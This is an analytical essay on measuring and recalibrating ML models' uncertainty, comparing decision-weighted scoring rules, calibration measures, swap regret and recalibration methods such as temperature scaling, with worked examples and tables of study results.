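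For yes-or-no outcomes, the prediction is a set of possible answers instead of an interval, and such sets are much less informative. Suppose two patients have true risks of a disease of 10% and 30%. "No disease" alone would be right 90% of the time for the first and 70% for the second, so a set with 95% coverage for each patient has to contain both answers. A doctor who treats patients with a risk above 20% should treat only the second, but can't tell the two apart from their identical sets.

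## The case for scoring the decision itself

A model can do at least as well as another on both ranking and calibration measures and still lead to worse decisions, so neither kind of measure shows how useful a model's uncertainty is to the person who acts on it. On this view, an evaluator should work out which decisions the predictions lead to and add up the losses from those decisions.

Suppose patients fall into four equally common groups, with true risks of 5%, 25%, 50% and 90%. Model C assigns 15% to both of the two lowest-risk groups, and Model D assigns 70% to both of the two highest-risk groups. Their other probabilities are correct.

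| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risks | 15%, 15%, 50%, 90% | 5%, 25%, 70%, 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC (ill against healthy) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.149 | 0.164 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Average cost if a false negative costs 4 and a false positive 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Model C ties or wins on all four standard measures. But with these costs, a doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 20%, and Model C estimates a risk of 15% for the group whose actual risk is 25%, so that group goes untreated. Model D's mistake is harmless here because both of the groups it merges need treatment. For an operation that is worthwhile only above a risk of 60%, Model C would be the better choice.

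### Scoring rules as averages over thresholds

Models C and D show that even a proper scoring rule can favour the wrong model for a particular user. The reason is that each such rule averages the costs of many users with different thresholds. To see this, scale the costs so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. The cost threshold from the section on costs and risks is then c itself. If the event happens, a user with threshold c loses 1 − c when the forecast f is at or below c, and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't happen, the user loses c when f is above c. Averaging over users with weights π(c) gives

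loss if the event happens = ∫ (1 − c) π(c) dc, from f to 1

loss if it does not = ∫ c π(c) dc, from 0 to f.

A constant weight of 2 turns these into (1 − f)² and f², which is the Brier score. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) turns them into −ln f and −ln(1 − f), the negative log-likelihood. Putting all the weight at c = 0.5 gives a loss of 1 for a forecast on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes corresponds to some choice of weights.

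Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights "pathological". Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. Log-likelihood gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, and the weight grows without limit towards 0 and 1, where one kind of error hardly matters and the user hardly needs a forecast. The Brier score's weights are flat, so the word seems harsh, but they put half the total on users for whom a false alarm is worse than a miss, which is unusual in medicine. The flat weights also explain why, in the table, Model D's merger, which affects thresholds from 50% to 90%, adds 0.020 to its Brier score, while Model C's, which affects only those from 5% to 25%, adds 0.005.

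### When a measure matches a family of decisions

Schneider and colleagues turn this idea into a test for any measure. Let f be a model's predictions on a dataset, y the outcomes, and U_θ(f, y) the payoff to someone who faces costs θ and takes the best action according to f. A measure M, for which lower is better, is decision-aligned with a family of decisions if there are weights π such that, for any outcomes y, some strictly increasing function h gives

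h(M(f, y)) = −∫ U_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ for every f.

The weights must be the same for all outcomes, though h may depend on the outcomes. In other words, the measure must order any two sets of predictions the same way their average costs do, including ties.

ECE can't pass this test for decisions made one input at a time. When a doctor decides on each patient separately, changing one patient's forecast changes the total cost by an amount that doesn't depend on anyone else's forecast. The same change can make ECE better or worse depending on the other patients' forecasts. Suppose a bin runs from 45% to 55% and contains two patients, one of whom turns out to be ill. If the forecasts are 48% and 52%, their average is exactly right, and raising the 48% to 52% creates an error of two points. If both forecasts are 48%, raising one of them to 52% removes an error of two points.

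The area under the retention curve, the curve of selective error from the section on ranking, has the same problem. Suppose a correct answer has 90% confidence and a wrong one has 80%. The error rate is 1/2 for both together and 0 for the more confident one, so the area is 1/4. If the correct answer's confidence falls to 51%, the wrong answer ranks first and the area rises to 3/4. If the second answer were also correct, with 99% confidence, the area would be zero before and after the fall.

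This test is demanding because a single conceivable pair of predictions in the wrong order is enough to fail it. The result also depends on the family of decisions. Someone who accepts the most confident 90% of answers is accepting a fixed share rather than deciding case by case. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all such shares, with equal weight on each, so it is aligned with decisions of this kind.

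### Picking the top few and abstaining at a price

In top-k selection, a user picks the k candidates with the highest predicted probabilities, and the payoff is the share of those k that turn out positive. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the seven classification measures they examined is aligned with this task. A short proof covers most of them. If every candidate turns out negative, every selection has a payoff of zero, so an aligned measure would have to give all possible predictions the same value. The Brier score does not, since it is 1/16 for a model that forecasts 25% for every candidate and 9/16 for one that forecasts 75%.

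They used AUROC only to measure how well uncertainty detects errors. But AUROC for separating positive from negative candidates passes the test for top-k selection if both outcomes occur and no scores tie. If we multiply the share of positives in the top k by k and add up the results for every k below the number of candidates, we get the number of candidates ranked below each positive, summed over all positives. For fixed outcomes, this total rises and falls exactly with AUROC. The sum weights each list in proportion to k, so a list of 500 counts a hundred times as much as a list of 5. This weighting is a poor fit for someone who picks only the top 1%, but the result shows that a ranking measure can also be a decision measure.

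For regression, the paper considers abstention at a price λ under squared error, where, as before, the best policy is to answer when the stated variance σ² is at most λ. With weights of 1/λ² on all prices above some small ε, the average cost of a prediction with error e is

∫ λ/λ² dλ (from ε to σ²) + e² ∫ 1/λ² dλ (from σ² upwards) = ln σ² − ln ε + e²/σ².

Apart from constants, this integral is twice the negative log-likelihood of a normal prediction. Log-likelihood is therefore aligned with abstention as long as all variances and abstention penalties exceed ε. Without that floor, the integral is infinite and the alignment fails. Even with it, a penalty ten times lower gets a hundred times the weight, so log-likelihood mostly reflects users who can abstain with almost no penalty. Mean squared error corresponds to the opposite extreme, a penalty so high that nobody abstains.

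### Weighting by plausible costs

The paper's proposal is to choose the decisions and weights openly and use the average cost itself as the measure:

M_π(f, y) = −∫ U_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ.

For yes-or-no decisions, Schneider and colleagues weight thresholds with a beta distribution that peaks at 10%. Its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 3.3%, 14.8% and 36.4%, which correspond to treating a false negative as 29, 5.8 and 1.7 times as bad as a false positive. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles is close to the 5% to 40% that clinicians considered reasonable in the ovarian tumour study. For top-k selection, the weights peak at picking 1% of candidates, and for abstention they peak at a penalty of 10% of the variance of the outcomes. With the weights for yes-or-no decisions, failing to separate two groups adds about 0.009 to Model C's average loss and less than 0.0001 to Model D's, so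 Model D now performs better.

To test the measures, the researchers trained ten classifiers on each of five datasets and ten regression models on each of five others. The models ranged from linear models to deep ensembles. On 100 resampled test sets, the researchers ranked the models by each measure and by their payoff in each kind of decision. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs, not 80% as the paper states. The table shows the median results, averaged over the five datasets.

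| Measure | Yes-or-no decisions | Top-k, classification | Abstention at a price | Top-k, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.58 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Mean squared error | – | – | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| ECE | 0.39 | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Area under the retention curve | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Prior-weighted measure for that decision | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

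The new measures have the highest average in every column, but the comparison favours them. The researchers drew the costs for the payoffs from the same weights that define the measures, and computed the payoffs and the measures on the same test cases. For yes-or-no decisions, the new measures put about 85% of pairs in the right order, a modest improvement on 80% for log-likelihood. In top-k classification, the new measure did best on only three of the five datasets, and much of its average comes from a perfect 1.00 on one of them.

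The 0.91 in the last column deserves the least trust. The payoff there is the average outcome of the selected items minus a risk penalty, but the penalty uses the model's stated variance instead of its actual errors. A model can therefore raise its payoff by understating its uncertainty.

The evidence for abstention is stronger. The new measure had a tau of 0.67, much higher than the 0.13 for log-likelihood, and did best on all five datasets.

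A more realistic test used an offshore wind farm whose operator bids at noon to sell an amount of electricity for each hour of the next day. The operator may have to pay if the farm delivers more or less than the bid, so it can be better not to bid when the forecast is too uncertain. The researchers trained their models on data from June to November 2024, applied a published bidding rule to Belgian prices for December, and resampled that month's days 100 times. For 11 pm on one night, most of the models led to bids that lost money, while linear regression's variance was large enough that the rule placed no bid.

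| Measure | Median tau with trading profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Area under the retention curve | −0.07 | −0.42 to 0.38 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| The two new measures | 0.16 each | −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42 |

The ranges for both new measures include zero, although Schneider and colleagues describe them as the only measures with stable positive alignment. A tau of 0.16 means that 58% of model pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The case does show that choosing a model by its ECE could have been worse than choosing at random, though it covers only one month at one wind farm.

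Two further cases used payoffs from lending. For credit approval, where each customer had a different cost threshold, the measure for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the lender's results. For peer-to-peer loans bought from a fixed budget, the top-k measure came second.

### Guarantees for users nobody has met

An average over plausible users can hide a user for whom the forecasts work badly. Other researchers therefore look at the worst case over all users instead of choosing weights.

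*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a good score on one scoring rule doesn't guarantee good decisions for every user. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a forecaster who always states 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time. A user can bet at 9-to-1 odds, where betting on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and betting against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. With a constant forecast of 50%, the user always bets on the event and earns an average of 0.4 per round. Following the forecaster earns only 0.3, because the event still happens on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0%, and at these odds any probability above 10% justifies betting on it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same kind of failure is possible for any single bounded scoring rule.

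Their alternative, the U-calibration error, is the most that any user with bounded stakes can lose by taking the forecasts at face value instead of always acting on the base rate. For gains and losses between −1 and 1, the loss per forecast is at most four times the ECE. A small ECE therefore keeps this loss small for every such user.

The reverse isn't true. If a forecaster who always states 50% shifts each forecast by a different tiny amount towards the actual outcome, no user is worse off. But every stated value is now unique, so the calibration error computed value by value rises from zero to nearly 0.5. The U-calibration error can also be estimated without checking every possible user, because the worst case among scoring rules with a single threshold is always at least half of it.

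A low U-calibration error is easy to achieve because the measure compares forecasts only with the base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate has a U-calibration error of zero, and so does one who predicts every outcome perfectly. Users can use the measure to identify a model they shouldn't trust, but not to tell which of two trustworthy models is more useful.

Swap regret, a stricter standard, is the most that a user could have gained in hindsight by consistently replacing one action with another, such as taking an umbrella on all the days they left it at home. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no user who takes them at face value has any swap regret. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) restates the known result that squared calibration error, the reliability term of the Brier score, equals the swap regret of a user whose loss is the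 squared error of the forecast.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, build on a measure by Hu and Wu called calibration decision loss, or CDL. It is the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and it satisfies

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

An ECE of 0.02 therefore guarantees that nobody loses more than 0.04 per decision by trusting the forecasts, and the worst loss could be as small as 0.0004. But no finite sample gives a reliable direct estimate of CDL. Suppose calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every forecast in a sample is different, so the best action for each can be picked in hindsight from its single outcome. The apparent swap regret is then at least 1/9 for any sample size, although the true value is zero.

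Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this by asking users to round the forecasts before acting on them. Their measure, SCDL, rounds each forecast up or down at random to a grid, keeping its average unchanged. The grid is about as coarse as the calibration error found. Anyone who rounds in the same way has a swap regret of at most four times SCDL. With T cases, the error in estimating SCDL shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/∛T for binned ECE. The practical gain is less clear. In a simulation where the model's probabilities ran in the wrong direction, ECE still correlated strongly with one user's actual swap regret, while SCDL correlated only moderately.

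A model that always states the base rate also has no swap regret, so comparing informative models with uninformative ones requires something else. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) partly provide this in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. They point out that binned ECE can favour a vague model over an honest one. With n cases in m bins, a model that reports the true probabilities still has a measured error of around √(m/n) by chance. If half of all events happen, a model that always states 50% has an error of only around √(1/n), because all its cases fall in one bin.

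Their remedy is to add up the differences between forecast and outcome in each bin, square each bin's sum, and divide the total of the squares by n². The expected score has one part that is zero for true probabilities and another that no forecast can change, so forecasting the true probabilities is always optimal. Among calibrated models, the expected score is the Brier score divided by n, so a model that is at least as useful as another to every possible user never has a worse expected score. This guarantee covers only pairs of models on which all users agree. Models C and D suit different users, and C would get the better score, as it does under the Brier score. In tests on photographs, changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the trend in the usual error across versions of a network, but did not reverse the trend in the new measure.

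### Who chooses the decisions?

A hospital that knows its costs can add them up directly. Someone who publishes a benchmark or a general-purpose model doesn't know who will use it, so critics object that any choice of decisions and weights is arbitrary. The choice is also open to abuse, because a developer can pick the weights that favour their own model. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend setting the weights in advance from knowledge of the field, publishing them, and reporting results for at least two kinds of decision alongside the standard measures.

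Their main reply is that using a standard score for yes-or-no decisions doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because such a score has unstated weights of its own. They also tested the effect of wrong weights. They kept the peak of their measure for yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 10%, but moved the peak of the users' actual thresholds to 20%, 50% and then 90%. The measure's agreement with payoffs was unchanged at 20% and slightly lower at 50% and 90%. Even at 90%, where a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the measure remained among the best. Results for abstention were similar.

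This is reassuring, but it also weakens the case against the standard scores. If models that do well at one threshold usually do well at others, the Brier score's flat weights can't do much harm. In a further experiment with more than two classes, the Brier score did as well as the new measure. Models C and D show that the weights can reverse a comparison, but the experiments suggest this is uncommon among real models.

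The kind of decision matters more. Model A from the first section, with its halved standard deviations, never has a lower loss than the constant Model B, whatever the penalty for abstaining, so no weighting of the penalties can favour it. Yet Model A is better for a user who must keep exactly two predictions. A benchmark that covered only one of these decisions would mislead anyone who faced the other.

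A developer can help unforeseen users by publishing the loss at every threshold instead of an average, much as a decision curve shows net benefit at each threshold, and by adding a worst-case bound. But all these scores are computed from a model's uncorrected numbers, so they can lead a developer to reject a model like A that a single constant would fix.

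## Whether recalibration can fix the scale and leave the ranking alone

People who put ranking first plan to fix the scale later with a small set of labelled cases, which works only if recalibration preserves the order. Others expect calibration to also make a model's uncertainty scores better at distinguishing its mistakes from its correct predictions. Each expectation is right for some recalibration methods and wrong for others, depending on what the method does to the order of the inputs.

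### What a strictly monotone map cannot change

Let s(x) be a model's confidence in its answer to x, and let φ be a strictly increasing function. For any two inputs,

s(x₁) > s(x₂) exactly when φ(s(x₁)) > φ(s(x₂)).

For any threshold τ, the inputs with s(x) ≥ τ are therefore the same as those with φ(s(x)) ≥ φ(τ). A model that abstains below φ(τ) on the recalibrated scores accepts the same inputs and makes the same mistakes as one that abstains below τ on the original scores. This holds for every τ, so the curve of selective error against acceptance rate, the area under it and the AUROC all stay the same.

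An operator has to change the cutoff after recalibration. If recalibration turns 90% into 75%, an operator who keeps the old cutoff of 90% will accept fewer cases.

The proof also shows that such a map can't improve the ranking, because it can't move any wrong answer down the list.

### The common repairs

Here s is the stated value, f is a classifier's raw score for "yes", and z is the list of a network's raw scores, or logits, for the possible classes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

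| Method | New value | Effect on the order of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a constant | c × s, with c > 0 | None |
| Adding a constant | s + Q | None |
| Platt scaling | 1/(1 + exp(wf + b)) | None for the probability of yes, but can reorder inputs by confidence |
| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function of s | No reversals, but ties |
| Histogram binning | The observed accuracy in the bin that contains s | Ties, and possible reversals between bins |
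| Temperature scaling | Softmax of z/T | None with two classes, possible reversals with three or more |
| Vector scaling | Softmax after a separate adjustment for each class | Possible reversals, and the answer itself can change |
| Scaling by bins, for regression | s × the factor for its bin | None within a bin, possible reversals between bins |

Multiplying every uncertainty estimate by the same positive constant preserves their order and their ratios. Adding a constant preserves their order but not their ratios, which is enough for ranking cases for review but not for setting interval widths.

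John Platt devised Platt scaling for support vector machines, whose scores are not probabilities. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the version in the table, with w and b fitted on labelled cases. When w is negative, the map is strictly increasing in f, so the ranking of patients by risk stays the same. The invariance proof covers only the score that the map acts on, so the ranking of answers by confidence may still change. Suppose a model gives one patient a 10% chance of disease and another 80%. It is 90% confident that the first is healthy and 80% confident that the second is ill. If the model underestimates the risk of disease and the fit adds 1 to the log-odds, the chances become 23% and 92%. The model is now 77% confident about the first patient and 92% about the second, so the less confident answer, which goes to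 the reviewer, is now the first patient's instead of the second's.

Isotonic regression merges neighbouring scores wherever the held-out outcomes don't support their order. In the earlier example of ten ranked answers, the sixth and the tenth were wrong. Isotonic regression fitted to those ten gives the first five a value of 100%, the next four 75% and the last 0%. Accepting exactly seven answers then means choosing two of the four tied ones. The ties raise the AUROC on these ten answers from 0.81 to 0.91, because the wrong sixth answer no longer ranks above three correct ones. But these answers were used to fit the regression, and on new data the ties discard whatever useful order the scores had within each merged group. Breaking ties by the original score restores the old order, so it makes sense to store both numbers and use the recalibrated one only where the scale matters.

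Histogram binning, a cruder method, divides the scores into a fixed number of bins and replaces each score with the share of correct held-out answers in its bin. Those shares need not rise from one bin to the next. If two neighbouring bins have true accuracies of 90% and 92% and each contains 100 held-out cases, the less accurate bin will have the higher share of correct answers roughly a quarter of the time.

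*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that yes-or-no calibration methods usually handle many classes by recalibrating each class probability separately. With 1,000 classes and 25,000 labelled images, each fit has only 25 positive examples. Because the fits are independent, a different class can also end up with the highest probability, which changes the model's answer. Vector scaling has more parameters as the number of classes grows, and it overfits. The paper instead keeps only the top probability and recalibrates it to estimate whether the prediction is correct. All 25,000 images then inform one fit, and for methods such as histogram binning the answer can no longer change.

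For regression, Pernot tested scaling by bins, which sorts the stated uncertainties into groups of equal size and multiplies each group by its own factor. The right factor is the square root of the group's average squared ratio of error to stated uncertainty. (The paper prints the inverse, which would correct in the wrong direction.) A single bin gives ordinary rescaling, while one bin per case makes every uncertainty equal to the size of its own error, which is useless for new cases. With an intermediate number of bins, scaling can reverse the order of cases on either side of a bin boundary. If the factor is 1.5 below a stated uncertainty of 2 and 1.2 above it, then 1.9 becomes 2.85 while 2.1 becomes 2.52.

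Pernot fitted the scaling factors on 10,000 molecules and tested them on 13,885 others. The original uncertainties were about 1.8 times too large. Scaling by bins gave a lower log-likelihood on the test molecules than isotonic regression did, at every bin count from 2 to 99. Adding bins at first made the average calibration worse. It was worst at around 40 bins, which also gave the best agreement between errors and stated uncertainties within groups.

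### Temperature scaling with three or more classes

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to recalibrate neural networks. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, chosen to minimize negative log-likelihood on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the model's answers stay the same.

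Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, and leaves the model's answers unchanged. With two classes, it is also a strictly monotone map of confidence, so it preserves the ranking. The confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the larger logit minus the smaller, and it increases with d for any positive T.

With more classes, the confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ/T)),

where dⱼ is the distance from the top logit to the logit of each other class j. The sum can grow at different speeds for different inputs. Take two inputs with logits (2, 1, −10) and (2, 0, 0):

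| | Logits (2, 1, −10) | Logits (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Confidence at T = 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The model is more confident about the second input at temperature T = 1 and about the first at T = 2. Their ranking reverses at about T = 1.44 because the first input has one strong competing class, while the second has two weaker ones that gain more probability as the temperature rises.

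As T approaches zero, the ranking follows the gap between the top two logits, which is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. As T becomes very large, the ranking follows the gap between the top logit and the average logit, which is 4.3 for the first input and 1.3 for the second. The choice of temperature therefore also determines how much the logits below the top two affect the ranking.

Two predictions swap rank if their confidence curves cross once anywhere between temperature 1 and the fitted temperature, and the logits in the table did not need fine tuning for this to happen. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that swaps are very rare because two curves cross only at isolated temperatures, and only when the logits happen to be finely tuned. This doesn't show that swaps are rare, because the curves don't need to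 cross exactly at the fitted temperature. We need experiments to find out whether enough pairs swap to matter.

### When two uncertainties add up

Multiplying an uncertainty by a constant is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the constant applies to the whole uncertainty. If a model estimates noise in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) and its own lack of data (epistemic uncertainty) separately and then adds them, scaling only one of the two can change the ranking.

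| | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Sum | Sum with the epistemic part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Input 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Input 1 is more uncertain with the parts as they stand, but input 2 is more uncertain if the epistemic part should have been twice as large. Any factor above 1.33 reverses the order. Adding variances instead of standard deviations gives the same reversal in this example.

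A scale error in one part of the uncertainty causes a ranking error in the total, and no later correction of the total can undo it. This weakens the plan of ranking first and scaling later, because the parts must first be scaled correctly relative to each other. In the comparison by Heiss and colleagues, the disagreement among deep ensemble members needed a scaling factor about ten times larger than other methods did, so adding it unscaled to a noise estimate could leave it with almost no effect on the ranking. Fitting two factors instead of one, as CLEAR does, takes only a little more labelled data. Those who favour ranking can fairly call this a small repair, though it has to come before the ranking.

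### The distance to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot measure how much a better order could gain. Let a be the model's accuracy when it answers everything. If it could place all its correct answers ahead of its wrong ones, its accuracy at acceptance rate c would be

best(c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

With a perfect ranking, a model with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of inputs without a mistake, and at an acceptance rate of 90% it would be right on 89% of the inputs it accepted. The selective classification gap at a given acceptance rate is the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve minus the accuracy the model actually achieves. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the gap equals the extra area under the model's selective error curve compared with that of a perfect ranking.

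The paper bounds the gap by a sum of five terms:

- noise, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs
- limited capacity, the further accuracy lost because the actual classifier is worse than the best possible one
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
- sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n with n test cases
- a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data.

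(The printed formula for capacity doesn't match its description. If the true chance of yes is 20% and a classifier always answers yes, the formula gives zero.)

This is useful as a checklist, but the terms can add up to more than the gap. Suppose half the inputs have a 95% chance of a correct answer and half have 65%, and the model's confidence separates them no better than chance. If half the inputs are accepted, a perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy and the model gives 80%, so the gap is 20 points. Noise and capacity together equal the error rate on the accepted inputs, which is 20 points. Ranking error adds another 15, because accepting only the better half would give 95% accuracy, so the bound is 35 points.

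An exact split is available from the start of the paper's own proof:

gap = [best(c) − accuracy on the inputs most likely to be right] + ranking error.

In the example, that is 5 points plus 15. No ranking based on the inputs can recover the 5 points, because an answer with a 95% chance of being right is still sometimes wrong. A better ranking could recover the 15 points, but a strictly monotone map can't, because it changes neither term.

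Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and averaged the results over five runs. They compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which relabels uncertain examples during training), and a deep ensemble of five networks. The figures below come from a chapter on the same experiments in Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025).

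| | Small network: gap / ECE | ResNet-18: gap / ECE | WideResNet-50: gap / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

The small network is the clearest case. Temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 14.2 percentage points to 0.8, but the gap barely changed. So the swaps in ranking that temperature scaling can cause made almost no difference here, even with 100 classes.

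The ensemble reduced the gap by 16% to 24%. Rabanser and Papernot credit this to better ordering, but some of it may come from more accurate classification. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, show that this kind of area remains sensitive to accuracy even after subtracting the perfect curve. The largest difference in the table, between the small network and the other two, may also partly reflect differences in accuracy.

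Changes in the data did more damage than any choice of method. On CIFAR-10, the gap grew from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 on the most heavily corrupted ones.

The thesis lists binning and vector scaling among the methods that can close the gap, since both can change the order. The paper advises against them, citing *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* as evidence that histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lower the AUROC. The paper's advice is better because, although a method has to change the order to improve it, most changes make it worse.

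### Does calibration help a model spot its mistakes?

Two studies from 2023 seem to contradict each other on whether calibration helps tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues conclude in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this, while Galil and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling helps greatly.

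Most of the methods that Zhu and colleagues tested change how the network learns, rather than applying a map to a finished model. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, label smoothing trains it towards targets slightly below 100%, and focal loss gives less weight to examples it already gets right. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for separating right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10.

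| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 90.8 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 90.7 |
| WideResNet | 93.2 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 91.9 |
| DenseNet | 92.9 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 91.3 |

Ordinary training gave the best ranking on all four networks, but other training methods improved calibration on ResNet110, where mixup reduced ECE from 4.1 to 3.0 percentage points and focal loss reduced it to 1.6.

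According to the research, these methods bring average confidence into line with accuracy by making the network less sure of its correct answers. If a network gives 90 correct answers at 99% confidence and 10 wrong ones at 85%, its average confidence is 97.6%, but its accuracy is only 90%. Lowering confidence in the correct answers to 91% brings the average to 90.4%, which nearly matches the accuracy, but it also shrinks the confidence gap between correct and wrong answers from 14 points to 6. In a real network, confidence varies within each group, so a smaller gap makes the two groups overlap more.

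The harm varies. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered ResNet110's AUROC by only about 2 points instead of 9. On CIFAR-10, mixup did better than ordinary training at one threshold. When the cutoff accepted 95% of ResNet110's correct answers, it also accepted 45% of the wrong ones after ordinary training, but 41% after mixup.

Calibration and ranking can improve together. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to settle where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and this improved both.

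Temperature scaling did much less harm in their results. A temperature fitted on held-out data made the ranking slightly worse, and even the best temperature for the test set hardly improved it. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) still repeats the broader claim that many popular calibration methods, including ones applied after training, are "more of a hindrance than a help".

Galil and colleagues looked at 523 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of them. But the gains went mainly to models whose fitted temperature was below 1, meaning that they had been underconfident, while models with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. (For some models, even ECE got worse, because the fit minimizes the negative log-likelihood instead of ECE.)

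That pattern removes most of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident. Correcting overconfidence requires a temperature above 1, and Galil and colleagues also saw losses in that range. The two extremes of temperature suggest a reason: lowering the temperature makes the ranking depend more on the gap between the top two classes' scores, while raising it gives more influence to hundreds of classes that were never likely answers.

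Label smoothing and mixup lower a network's confidence, so networks trained with them are likely candidates for a temperature below 1. Some of the improvement that Galil and colleagues found could therefore come from repairing the kind of damage that Zhu and colleagues measured. This is a guess, but it would explain why temperature scaling helped a large collection of pretrained models so much and did nothing for the CIFAR-100 networks.

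The kind of method therefore explains the harm from training-time calibration, and much of the rest depends on whether the temperature is above or below 1. The size of the gains on ImageNet is harder to explain. Anyone can check in minutes how recalibration affects their own model's ranking, using only the held-out labels they already need to fit the temperature.

### Why calibration within groups improves the ranking

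A recalibration map that uses only the confidence score can't reduce grouping loss, the harm done when inputs with the same score differ in risk. Zollo and colleagues point out that abstaining to improve calibration can also lower accuracy. Among inputs with a stated confidence of 70%, a system might reject those it has a 99% chance of getting right, because 70% is too low for them, and keep those it has a 70% chance of getting right. If the system can tell the two groups apart, however, it could raise the first group's confidence to 99%, which fixes the calibration and moves those inputs to the top of the ranking.

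Correcting each group separately improves the ranking because it uses group membership as well as the score. If the corrected value is the true accuracy for that score in that group, the inputs accepted first are always those the model is most likely to get right given their score and group, so no other ranking based on those two can do better.

Multicalibration extends this to a large collection of groups, which may overlap. It is the condition that Denuit and colleagues wanted for insurance prices. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let w(x) be a weighting between −1 and 1 that picks out some part of the inputs. The multicalibration error is the largest value of

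|E[(Y − s(X)) w(X)]|

over all the weightings in the collection. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident about every photograph, but it is right on 95% of daytime pictures and 65% of night-time ones, and the two are equally common. Its ordinary calibration error is zero. With a weight of 1 for day and −1 for night, its multicalibration error is 0.15.

A small multicalibration error limits how bad the ranking can be. At acceptance rate c, let A be the inputs that the model accepts and A* the inputs that really are most likely to be right. Define δ(x) as 1 for inputs only in A*, −1 for inputs only in A, and 0 for the rest. The accuracy lost to poor ranking is E[Yδ]/c. Since A contains the highest stated confidences, E[sδ] can't be positive, so

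ranking error ≤ E[(Y − s)δ]/c ≤ multicalibration error/c,

provided that δ is among the weightings. That proviso is demanding, because δ depends on which inputs really are the safest, and nobody knows that in advance. A developer who checks only a few named groups gets no such guarantee, though the ranking between those groups still improves.

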